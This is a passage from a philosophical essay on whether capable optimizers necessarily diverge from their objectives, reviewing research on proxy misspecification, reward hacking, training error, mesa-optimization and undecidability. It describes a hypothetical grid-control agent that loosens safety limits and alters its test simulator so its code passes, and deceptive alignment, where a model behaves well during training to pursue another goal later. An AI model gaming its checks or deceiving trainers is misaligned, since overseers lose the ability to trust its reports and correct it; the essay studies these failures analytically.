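If minimal balance holds, a system that fully optimizes for the proxy cannot reach the best state, because it minimizes every omitted feature. If actual balance holds, the system eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes the number of papers it publishes. Publishing more papers of slightly less significance might be an improvement, but publishing a great many with no significance at all would be worse than what the department has now.

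These conditions plausibly hold for many proxies, but not for all. In another of Neth's examples, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and *x* + *y* can't exceed 5. A system that maximizes only *y* reaches the best possible state, with *y* at 5 and *x* at 0, even though its proxy leaves out *x*, which people also value. An omission does harm only if people would want to keep some of the omitted feature when resources are scarce.

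Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe cases in which incomplete proxies work well. If the system leaves the omitted attributes untouched, and the proxy values the others exactly as the designer would in that situation, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The designer can also regularly replace the proxy with one for whichever attributes matter most at that moment. This produces steady improvement as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too fast for the designer to react. Combining the two methods leads to the best feasible state, given some assumptions about the shape of *U* and *C*.

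Neth objects that these methods require designers to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and designers use a proxy because they cannot do this. This is a strong practical objection, but the methods still show that an incomplete proxy and a powerful optimizer do not guarantee failure. To guarantee it, the proxy must also stay fixed, and the system must be free to sacrifice what the proxy omits.

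### Can raising a proxy be guaranteed never to hurt?

Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a guarantee that covers every improvement in a proxy, and not just the final result. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let *J*(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the designer's true reward function, and *J*′(π) its expected total under the proxy. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

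*J*′(π) > *J*′(π′) and *J*(π) < *J*(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition is strict, because one such pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their main theorem. If the set of policies contains some policy and all the policies sufficiently similar to it, then the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem excludes trivial reward functions, which give every policy the same total reward. The set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with certain probabilities, meets the theorem's condition.

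A proxy can rank outcomes correctly and still fail, because expected reward is an average. Suppose a route planner chooses among three routes worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the driver, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.9 and 0, which preserves their order. A planner that takes the best route on 60 per cent of days and the worst on 40 per cent has an expected value of 0.6 on both scales. If it switches to the middle route every day, the proxy rises to 0.9 and the true value falls to 0.5. Changing how often the planner takes each route can raise the proxy and lower the true value whenever the two scales differ in the relative spacing of the routes.

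This theorem covers every proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, but it guarantees only that some way of raising the proxy would lower the true reward. Optimizing the proxy can still end well. In the example, a planner that fully maximized the proxy would take the best route every day, which is exactly what the driver wants.

The result also changes when the planner has fewer options. If it has to choose one route and stick to it, there are only three policies, and raising the proxy never hurts the driver. Even a cruder proxy that scored both of the better routes 1 and the worst 0 would be safe in this sense. Skalse and colleagues showed that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies and for finite sets of stochastic ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version for finite sets. If the policies' visit counts (how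 often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line, then any true reward function has at least one non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it.

On restricted sets of policies, some imperfect proxy is safe, although designers still have to find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves this for a set of just two policies, one optimal for a repaired reward function and the other a reference. There may be no such guarantee for an agent's mistaken beliefs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a theory that also covers errors in an agent's model of the world, and finds a similar impossibility result but no matching guarantee for finite sets.

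### One wrong value

Cross and colleagues ask what can go wrong when a proxy passes a strict test of similarity to human values. Under their definition, an optimizer brings the expected value of its target ever closer to the maximum as its power grows. They call a target *g* catastrophic for the human value function *f* if optimizing for *g* drives the expected value of *f* to its lowest possible level as power grows without limit. This must happen for every such optimizer, whatever the initial probabilities of the states.

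Their simplest world has a finite number of states, written |*X*|, and both functions give each state a value from 0 to 1. The test accepts *g* if it disagrees with *f* on no more than a fraction *β* of the states. Suppose that *f* is not constant and that people rate no state as perfect, which would be a value of 1. A catastrophic proxy that passes the test then exists if and only if

*β* ≥ 1/|*X*|.

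If *β* is below this threshold, *g* can't differ from *f* on even one state, so the two functions are the same. If *β* is at or above the threshold, we can build a catastrophic proxy by changing the value of the state that people consider worst to 1. The proxy then ranks that state above all others, so every optimizer for the proxy ends up there.

For example, an AI agent might control two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People would prefer both trains to go straight on, which they value at 0.9. An unnecessary turn slows a train down, so if only one train turns, they value the result at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is. If both turn, they crash, which people value at 0. The proxy assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1. A test that allows a proxy to be wrong about one setting in four would accept it. With twenty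 switches there would be 2²⁰ settings, just over a million, and the test would have to reject a proxy that was wrong about only one of them.

People who are easier to please are safer. If *f* takes at least three different values and people rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy passes the test if and only if *β* is at least

(number of perfect states + 1)/|*X*|.

This is because the proxy now has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one. In a world of 1,000 states, 49 of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about 50 states, so a test with *β* below 5 per cent would exclude every such proxy. If no states were perfect, *β* would have to be below 0.1 per cent.

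Cross and colleagues reach a bleaker result for a continuous world, represented as a cube with any number of dimensions. Both functions vary continuously and take every value from 0 to 1. The test samples states from some probability density, and accepts *g* if the chance that it differs from *f* by more than *α* is less than *β*. For every such *f*, and however small *α* and *β* are, some catastrophic proxy passes. To prove this, they lower the highest values of *f* slightly, so that no state keeps the value 1, and then add a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the state people consider worst. A second narrow spike, pointing down to 0, keeps the range of values complete. If the spikes are narrow enough, the test will almost never sample them.

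These theorems prove only that some proxy is catastrophic. Cross and colleagues stress that the theorems do not show how likely training is to produce one, and that the proxy in their proof is not a natural one. To estimate that likelihood, we would need to know how probable each possible proxy is. They suggest a distribution that favours simple functions, but its probabilities would depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

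The proof also depends on *f* and *g* being able to change arbitrarily steeply. If their steepness were limited, the spike would need a minimum width, and a strict enough test that sampled the area around it would exclude it. In a world with many dimensions, however, that area could be so small that no practical test would be strict enough.

Another theorem covers proxies that include everything people value but weigh it differently, which Neth thinks the earlier model neglects. Suppose that a restaurant's AI agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do. It can spend the budget on many cheap meals or on fewer good ones. In some feasible states, it can't improve either attribute without making the other worse. When the set of feasible states is bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind drives human value to a level *η* or below if and only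 if people value one of those states at *η* or less. So an agent optimizing some proxy that rewards satisfaction would still sacrifice satisfaction entirely for more meals. But the theorem again shows only that some proxy has this effect, not that every one does, and for certain unusual sets of feasible states no proxy of this kind is even partly catastrophic.

Even a small error in a proxy can make it fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a final goal worth *M* and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the final one. The proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of *M*/20. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If 99 steps without reward follow each success, the agent earns an average of *M*/100 per step. It would earn *M*/20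 on every step by staying at the instrumental goal, so an agent that maximizes the proxy never moves on. If the delay were short enough, the agent would earn more by pursuing the final goal, and the error would do no harm.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to a theorem about every proxy that people could realistically specify. A consequentialist objective, in the paper's sense, scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. With such an objective, a designer can reward an AI system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the system may also find methods the designer would never have allowed.

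In their model, the designer's true reward function *r* gives each outcome a value from −1 to 1. The designer fixes a proxy *r̂* in advance. A highly capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximizes *r̂*.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *T*, which they place between the expected results of following an uninformed policy and of optimizing for an uninformed objective. They expect the second to usually be far worse. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and would probably destroy much of what people value.

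Their main theorem states how much information about *r* the proxy must contain if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold:

*I*(*r*; *r̂*) ≥ *D*(*T*, *q*)/*p*.

Here *I*(*r*; *r̂*) is the information in bits. The number *q* is the expected true reward from the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. The number *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and *p* is the highest of these figures. *D* is the relative entropy, which measures how different two probabilities are:

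*D*(*T*, *q*) = *T* log₂(*T*/*q*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *q*)).

*D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by *p* because the designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Ranking a safe outcome first doesn't help much if the agent can't reach it, so the next outcome in the ranking must be safe too, and so on for roughly 1/*p* outcomes.

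The size of the bound depends heavily on these numbers. If *T* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001, then *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is also one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot of human feedback but little data to store. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures. For a coding agent, an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. However, if a fair share of outcomes are safe, picking out a safe one takes far fewer bits than writing it out in full.

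The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one power cut was bad would learn nothing about another that lasted a second longer. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, so that the agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound would still be very large if the outcomes in a group tended to be attainable together, and leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

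Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Because most cuts are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could correct this fault once they knew about it, and Marklund and colleagues accept that "no single bad outcome is inevitable", but they worry that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

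Given its assumptions, the theorem covers every way of producing a fixed proxy from too little information. But it concerns performance averaged over the preferences the designer might have and the environments the agent might face, so an individual proxy could still turn out well by luck. The theorem also does not cover objectives that designers keep updating, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising way to reduce the risk.

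Another of their results, Goldilocks' law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. Such an agent starts with the best uninformed policies, and a parameter *λ* sets how far it may move away from them to raise the proxy. If there is some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they actually do, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive value of *λ* for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The right amount of optimization is therefore better than none, though too much leads to catastrophe. But a limited agent also can't provide all the benefits that a stronger one might.

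### The railway at different levels of power

The railway example shows how the same proxy can be nearly harmless or disastrous. The table below applies the Boltzmann optimizer, introduced earlier, to the junction. All four switch settings start out equally likely.

| Optimizing power *k* | Target is human values: expected human value | Target is human values: chance of a crash | Target is the proxy: expected human value | Target is the proxy: chance of a crash |
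|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 14% | 0.49 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.01% | 0.26 | 70% |

As power grows without limit, the expected human value approaches 0.9 if the target is human values and 0 if it is the proxy. Compared with not optimizing at all, optimizing for the proxy lowers expected human value by only about 0.01 at power 1, but by 0.24 at power 10.

The effect of optimization also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the chance of a crash is only 1 per cent before any optimization, and the other three settings are equally likely. The expected human value is then 0.66 at power 0. Optimizing for the same bad proxy raises it to 0.81 at power 10, because most of the probability moves from settings that delay a train to the one that lets both go straight on. At power 50 the expected value is down to 0.16. Goldilocks' law describes this pattern,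 and the mathematics is closely related, since the limited agent in that result chooses among policies according to the Boltzmann formula, with *λ* in place of *k*.

### Where the failure comes from

What we can prove about the junction is conditional: necessarily, if an optimizer has the proxy as its target, the expected human value approaches 0 as its power increases. On Fine's view, this necessity has a source in the nature of one or more things. One way to look for the source is to change one ingredient at a time and see whether the failure remains. (A source is not a cause, so this isn't decisive, but it does show what the proof relies on.)

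The case for blaming the optimizer is that the proxy overrates the crash just as much at power 0 as at power 10, but the crash becomes by far the most likely result only at power 10. Without strong optimization, the same proxy does little harm. Neth suggests that proxies may be acceptable if nobody optimizes for them too hard, and Marklund and colleagues attribute the risk to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few options. An essentialist can add that a *capable* optimizer needs power, because being capable means reaching high values of its target.

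But the same optimization power also raises expected human value to 0.87 when the target is human values. The proof uses only one fact about optimizers, that they concentrate probability on the states their target ranks highest, and this fact guarantees success when the target is right. If strong optimization alone caused the failure, people would lose out in both halves of the table.

Correcting a single number in the proxy would prevent the failure at every level of power, which suggests that the proxy is at fault instead. But it is a bad target only in relation to what the people at this junction want. A film crew that wanted to stage a crash between two empty trains might value the four settings exactly as the proxy does, and the optimizer would then serve them well.

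Whether a proxy fails also depends partly on human values. If people didn't mind which setting the agent chose, they would lose nothing, and people who rate more states as perfect can tolerate a less accurate proxy. Neth's balance conditions also depend on how people value combinations of features. The complexity of human values helps to explain why designers resort to proxies, but a proxy with a false peak can fail even when those values are simple. The theorem about continuous worlds applies just as well to a designer who cares only about the position of one lever.

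The failure also depends on which states are possible. If a mechanical lock prevented both switches from turning at once, the crash state would be impossible. The proxy agrees with human values about the other three states, so the same optimizer with the same proxy would do exactly as well as one that targeted human values. Scarcity plays a similar role in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the system reduces an omitted attribute because doing so frees resources for the attributes in its proxy.

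The failure therefore seems to have two causes, and neither is enough without the other. Optimization by its nature moves probability to the state that scores highest on the target. The two value functions, together with the range of possible states, explain why that state is the worst one for people.

The proxy differs from the human value function because one gives the crash a value of 1 and the other gives it 0, and they would differ even if nobody optimized for either. The essentialist claim is that optimizers must have such a mismatch, which does not follow from a proof that a mismatch must do harm under strong optimization.

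An essentialist might reply that many properties show themselves only under certain conditions. Salt dissolves only in a suitable liquid, but solubility is still a property of salt. Perhaps optimizers are likewise disposed to turn errors in their targets into harm, and perhaps this is what people mean when they call optimization inherently dangerous. The definition of an optimizer does support something like this, at least for errors at the top of the target. But an optimizer with the right target has the same disposition without being misaligned, just as salt in a dry jar is soluble without having dissolved.

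To conclude from this disposition that all capable optimizers are misaligned, one would have to show that every one of them has an error in its target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it "impractical, if not impossible" to specify all of someone's preferences, and Marklund and colleagues assume that human preferences are too complex to codify. These are reasons to expect errors, but they concern what designers can write down or communicate, so they apply to weak optimizers too.

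## Do the limits of learning and computation make divergence essential?

Even if the designers of a route planner wrote down exactly what the driver wants, training might still produce a planner that pursues something else, and the designers might have no reliable way to find out. Some recent papers call this mismatch unavoidable because training is never perfect. Others appeal to theorems about what computers can decide, and a few conclude that misalignment is inevitable. These arguments look more promising for the essentialist, because most would apply even if human wishes were easy to write down.

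### Three errors in training

In a preprint, Maier and colleagues examine what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its training objective. By their strict definition, a model satisfies its objective only if it does as well as any function could, averaged over all the situations it will meet in use. They argue that the assumption is almost surely false under realistic conditions.

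Let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of a model *f* over all those situations, so that lower is better. Four models matter:

- *f*₀ is the best of all possible functions.
- *f*₁ is the best model that the chosen design, such as a neural network of a certain size, can represent.
- *f*₂ is the model of that design that best fits the training data.
- *f*₃ is the model that training actually delivers.

The gap between the last model and the first, called the excess risk, then splits into three parts:

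*L*(*f*₃) − *L*(*f*₀) = [*L*(*f*₃) − *L*(*f*₂)] + [*L*(*f*₂) − *L*(*f*₁)] + [*L*(*f*₁) − *L*(*f*₀)]

These are, from left to right, the optimization error, the estimation error and the approximation error. Suppose the loss is the number of minutes a driver loses per journey compared with the route that turned out to be quickest. Even with the best possible route planner, the driver loses some time, because the planner cannot predict accidents.

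| Planner | Minutes lost per journey | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible (*f*₀) | 2.0 | none |
| Best the network can represent (*f*₁) | 2.5 | 0.5 (approximation) |
| Best fit to the recorded journeys (*f*₂) | 3.3 | 0.8 (estimation) |
| Delivered by training (*f*₃) | 3.7 | 0.4 (optimization) |

The excess risk is 1.7 minutes. Approximation error comes from the network's limited size, estimation error from a finite and possibly biased record, and optimization error from stopping the search for the best fit before it is complete.

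All three errors would vanish in the idealised case Maier and colleagues describe, with unlimited capacity, data and computing power. For small tasks, they can vanish on an ordinary computer. Noughts and crosses has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, so a program can learn the best move for each one from complete data and store it in a table. This shows that learning as such doesn't require error, although the program isn't a widely capable system.

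These errors shrink as the system improves, which is a difficulty for the view that misalignment is essential to optimization. Optimization error is the amount by which the search fell short, so a system with more of it is a worse optimizer. Approximation error shrinks as the network grows, and estimation error shrinks as the data improve. Similarly, no circle drawn on paper is perfectly round, because pencils have width and hands shake. But better drawings of circles have fewer of these faults, and nobody would include them in an account of what a circle is.

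She could limit her claim to physical optimizers, which are always finite. But then their finiteness would explain the divergence, and clerks, thermometers and everything people make are finite too.

### When finite data changes the target

Estimation error gives her a stronger argument. Maier and colleagues point out that the other two errors don't change the objective, whereas learning from finite data "directly alters the learning objective". Training lowers the average loss on the recorded journeys, which differs from the average loss on all journeys.

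A finite record also leaves most of a model's behaviour open. Suppose the planner uses ten yes-or-no facts about the day to decide whether to take the motorway. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of day. If the record covers 100 of them, then 2⁹²⁴ different rules fit it perfectly, and only one of these gives the right answer on every kind of day. Which rule the planner learns therefore depends on the biases of the training method.

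Deep learning tends to favour simple rules, so it often relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For a route planner, "take the motorway" is a simpler rule than working out how traffic will respond to rain, and the two may nearly always give the same route in the training data. When they give different routes, the planner picks the wrong one. This is misgeneralization, in which a model behaves well in situations like those in its training data and badly in others.

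Searching harder can make things worse. Suppose that a street festival closed the high street on several Tuesdays during the recorded year. A planner that stops training early has not yet picked up this coincidence, and it loses 3.1 minutes per journey. If training continues to the best fit, the planner learns to avoid the high street on Tuesdays and loses 3.3. The early planner has an optimization error of 3.1 − 3.3 = −0.2 minutes. (Maier and colleagues treat this error as never negative, but that is guaranteed only if one measures it on the training data.)

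They apply Goodhart's law to the gap between recorded and real situations, and they recommend limiting optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. But they also blame incomplete search and limited models for the failure of the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Their advice makes sense only if some of the resulting errors protect people from something worse.

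This is the essentialist's best case from learning theory, because more optimization takes the planner further from its objective. But the extra training optimized the loss on recorded journeys, and that loss fell. If the designers' given objective was to do well on the record, the planner came closer to it. The gap is between the record and the journeys the designers cared about, and Maier and colleagues describe the finite sample as a second source of misspecification. With a record of every kind of journey in the right proportions, the same extra training would have brought the loss down towards 2.5 minutes.

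Maier and colleagues also grant that a model generalizes correctly if its biases happen to match the structure of the world. One of the 2⁹²⁴ rules is right, and nothing prevents training from finding it. They expect that models will always misgeneralize on some inputs, even as models and datasets grow, but this doesn't imply that capability causes the misgeneralization.

Another source of error might grow with a system's power. A model that many people follow can change the world it predicts, an effect called performativity. Maier and colleagues leave it out of their argument because research on it is still preliminary. For example, a route planner might direct 1,000 drivers who can each take one of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus a minute for every 50 drivers on it, and road B takes 20 minutes plus a minute for every 50. If the planner has learned that A is quicker and sends everyone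 there, A takes 30 minutes, while the empty road B would take 20.

A planner with few users would not have this problem. A popular planner changes which advice is correct, but it can still give correct advice. If it forecasts 25 minutes for both roads and sends 750 drivers along A and 250 along B, the forecast comes true.

### Two optimizers and one gap

A trained model is sometimes itself an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) warn that a model may compute the desired function throughout training and then switch to another objective in use. They consider this unlikely in small models but theoretically possible in large ones.

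Suppose a training procedure looks for planners that achieve short travel times on the recorded trips, and it produces one that searches for the route with the most motorway. The procedure has met its target, because motorways were nearly always fastest on those trips. The planner also meets its own target, because it finds the route with the most motorway every time. Both optimizers succeed, but the planner pursues a different objective from the one it was given.

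On Fine's view, we should ask which thing's nature explains this gap. The training procedure by its nature favours models that score well on the data, but a planner that searched for the quickest route would score at least as well. Many training procedures, such as fitting a straight line to some points, never produce a second optimizer. The planner by its nature pushes outcomes towards its target, and it would do the same if the designers had asked for motorways. To explain the gap, we also have to mention the recorded year and the biases that selected among the rules that fit it. Even together, these explain only how the gap could arise.

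Capability matters more in the case that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A learned optimizer might work out that it is in training and behave as its trainers want until training ends, so that it can pursue a different objective afterwards. Only a capable system could do this, but it would have a reason to only if its objective already differed from the one its trainers gave it. Deception can therefore preserve that difference but cannot explain how it arose.

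### What Rice's theorem rules out

The arguments from computability begin with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how its code is written. Such a property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property.

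To see how this applies to alignment, suppose that we had a checker that could tell whether any program is aligned. Suppose also that a program that never produces any output doesn't count as aligned, since it never does what anyone asked. Let *Q* be a program that we know to be aligned. To find out whether some program *M* stops on an input *i*, we write a new program *N*. Whatever input *N* receives, it does the following:

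- It first runs *M* on *i* and ignores the result.
- If *M* stops, *N* then behaves exactly like *Q*.

If *M* stops, *N* computes the same thing as *Q* and is aligned. If *M* never stops, *N* never produces any output and is not aligned. The checker's verdict on *N* would therefore tell us whether *M* stops, and Turing proved that no program can always tell us this. So there is no such checker. (If a program that does nothing does count as aligned, the proof uses a known misaligned program instead of *Q* and swaps the verdicts.)

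The proof needs an aligned program to start from, either *Q* or the program that does nothing. If every program were misaligned, a perfect checker would be easy to write, because it could answer "misaligned" every time. So the following two claims can't both be true:

- No general test can tell which programs are aligned.
- No program is aligned.

People sometimes treat the first as a reason to believe the second, but it implies that the second is false.

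An essentialist can avoid the contradiction by limiting her claim to capable optimizers. Perhaps all aligned programs are simple, such as a program that prints the same harmless sentence forever. Rice's theorem is consistent with this but doesn't support it. Applying the theorem to the combined property of being capable and aligned doesn't help her either, because the theorem covers that property only if some program has it, and she claims that none does.

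Melo and colleagues explain the same limit with a program that contains a copy of the checker. The program runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves perfectly if the verdict is "misaligned", so the verdict is wrong either way.

The theorem applies to programs in general, not just optimizers. As Melo and colleagues note, it also means that no general test can tell whether a program will ever print the letter X. That doesn't mean every program will eventually print one, and likewise the theorem doesn't show that every optimizer is misaligned.

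### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no method of checking highly general AI systems can at once be infallible, recognise every safe system and run in a reasonable time. He argues that adding a second AI system to supervise the first does not help, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

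Gumbau Mezquita's most distinctive result concerns systems that modify their own code. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version *x* of a program into its next version, Φ(*x*). He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether Φ(*x*) has the same safety status as *x*. One of the conditions is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The theorem therefore assumes that safe programs exist, and it doesn't cover rules that always preserve safety.

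He concludes that a system can be certified to stay safe only if it has stopped changing what it computes. This goes beyond the theorem. Suppose the first version of a calculator adds one-digit numbers and rejects every other request, and each new version handles numbers one digit longer. The calculator never stops changing what it computes, but we can prove that no version will give a wrong sum. A general test for all self-modifying programs is impossible, but we don't need one to prove something about this program. The calculator is narrow, and a proof for a general system would be far harder.

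Gumbau Mezquita also shows that for any tester that examines only finitely many inputs at each stage, some system can fool it. He constructs a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs the tester will examine and badly on the rest. This misaligned system passes every test, but an aligned system would too, and he writes that his result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe".

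### From unpredictable to misaligned

Other writers do take the further step. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, claim a mathematical proof of "the inevitability of misalignment". They present it as a consequence of undecidability. The 2025 preprint of the same work, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, gives the reasoning informally:

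- A generally intelligent AI system must be computationally universal, meaning that it can in principle carry out any computation.
- By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.
- The AI system will meet such statements and have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable results.
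- Any further system that people add to control it will be incomplete too, so no finite series of controls can guarantee alignment.

At most, this shows that nobody can predict everything the system will do, and unpredictable behaviour need not be misaligned. Programmers can't predict every move their strong chess program will make, or they would play as well as it does, but the program still does what they built it to do.

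Universality doesn't prevent guarantees either. A computer could run any program but check each number before printing it, and print only even ones. Its users would lose no computing power, because they could have it print 2*n* wherever they wanted the answer *n*. No general method can predict whether a given program will make it print anything, since that would solve the halting problem, but we know it will never print an odd number. Alignment may be much harder to guarantee, but that would be because it is a far more complicated requirement, not because of universality.

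Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also had language models debate ethical questions while a human or another model tried to change their opinions. They found that proprietary models kept to a narrower range of views than open ones, and they attribute this to the proprietary models' guardrails. The experiments give evidence about how easily different models change their positions, not about whether every possible system is misaligned.

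### Rare, hard to check or unstable

*The Alignment Trap*, another preprint, opens with what it calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour. To teach a model those rules, they need examples that show where each one applies, but they can't produce a complete set of examples without already knowing all the rules. The paper concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible".

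However, people can often recognise examples of something they can't define. They can label photographs of cats without being able to define a cat, and a model can learn from those labels. If the paradox ruled out learning safety rules, it would also rule out learning to recognise cats. The paradox is more convincing as an argument that examples can't *guarantee* correct behaviour in every situation, but a model could still generalise correctly from them.

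The mathematical results in *The Alignment Trap* have a similar gap. One is that safe policies have measure zero among all policies, but a set of measure zero can have members, as we saw with the number one half. Another is that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, a single unsafe response is enough to show quickly that a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that a policy has no unsafe responses. As with Rice's theorem, this result requires some policies to be safe, because otherwise the answer would always be "unsafe" and no checking would be needed.

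The paper also argues that the acceptable alignment error approaches zero as systems become more capable. If a failure would do ten times as much damage, society may accept only a tenth of the probability. This is a plausible reason for caution, but it concerns the standard people apply. A system could become unacceptable by that standard without diverging any further from its objective.

The claim that comes closest to what an essentialist needs is that training for capability works against training for safety, because improving one generally worsens the other. But this is a claim about what usually happens, not what must happen. The experiments on retraining small models also found large safety improvements with little measured loss of capability.

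Yao (2025), who also wrote *The Alignment Trap*, argues in the preprint *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that any useful universal approximator must fail catastrophically. A universal approximator is a type of model that, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Yao uses "catastrophe" to mean a large change in output caused by a tiny change in input. He holds that real tasks have this sensitivity, so any model that performs them well must have it too.

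Yao's definition would also count a model that performed its task perfectly as catastrophic. A good noughts-and-crosses program has to choose a different move when a single square changes, and a good route planner should send the driver another way when a lorry overturns. Sudden changes in output are dangerous when they are mistakes, as when an invisible alteration to a photograph makes a model misidentify it. Yao concludes that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, but because his definition does not separate correct changes from mistaken ones, his argument does not show that universal approximators must diverge from their objectives.

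### Building in a guarantee

Melo and colleagues, writing in *Scientific Reports*, accept that no general test for alignment exists. But Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, they argue, and engineers don't have to start with one. Engineers can start with a finite set of components that they have proved to have some property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Everything they build this way then has the property, just as adding even numbers always gives an even number.

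The proposal needs a judge, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Most neural networks stop after a fixed number of operations, so if the inputs are *L* bits long, engineers could in principle try all 2*ᴸ* of them and run the judge on each result. But inputs of only 300 bits would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts.

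This works only if the model finishes and gives the judge something to examine. A language model that runs repeatedly as part of an autonomous agent may never finish, so Melo and colleagues want every system to have a guaranteed stopping point. A counter that shuts the system down after a fixed number of steps would provide one. They also propose a utility function with a penalty for time:

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

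Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching a state *s*, and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that rises with time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter, which stops the system whatever it pursues. The penalty gives the system a reason to stop only if it actually pursues *U*, and people who worry about inner misalignment doubt that it does.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a guaranteed stopping point makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned but does not ensure that it is. Engineers could use the same method to build a system that is guaranteed to behave badly. The replacement outputs may also make the system less accurate, and writing a judge that captures human values remains the main practical difficulty.

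Gumbau Mezquita objects that the problem reappears even if we consider only programs that stop. He accepts that exhaustive search can check any particular finite system, although this may take impossibly long. But a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds across *all* finite systems. This seriously limits universal certification, especially for a system that might turn itself into any other finite system, but it does not affect engineers who have built one system and proved one property of it by construction.

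A filter of this kind guarantees that every output is acceptable to the judge, but not that the system pursues the objective its designers gave it. A filtered planner might still favour motorways whenever several routes pass. An essentialist could therefore claim that some divergence remains despite the filter, but she would need another argument, because the undecidability theorems do not imply that the planner has the wrong preference among acceptable routes.

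## What would an essentialist have to show?

The arguments from proxies, learning and computation all fall short of the essentialist claim, but in different places, and their failures show what a better argument would need. To prove that diverging is part of what it is to be a capable optimizer, an essentialist would have to meet all of these conditions:

- She needs a definition of optimization that does not mention divergence. Otherwise her claim is true only by stipulation.
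- Every possible capable optimizer must diverge, including those that nobody could afford to build.
- The necessity must have its source in optimization, and not in proxies, designers or limited resources.
- Optimizers must not diverge merely for a reason that applies to everything.
- The divergence must come with capability. If it comes from a lack of capability, better optimizers will have less of it.
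- An explanation must lead from the nature of optimization to the divergence.

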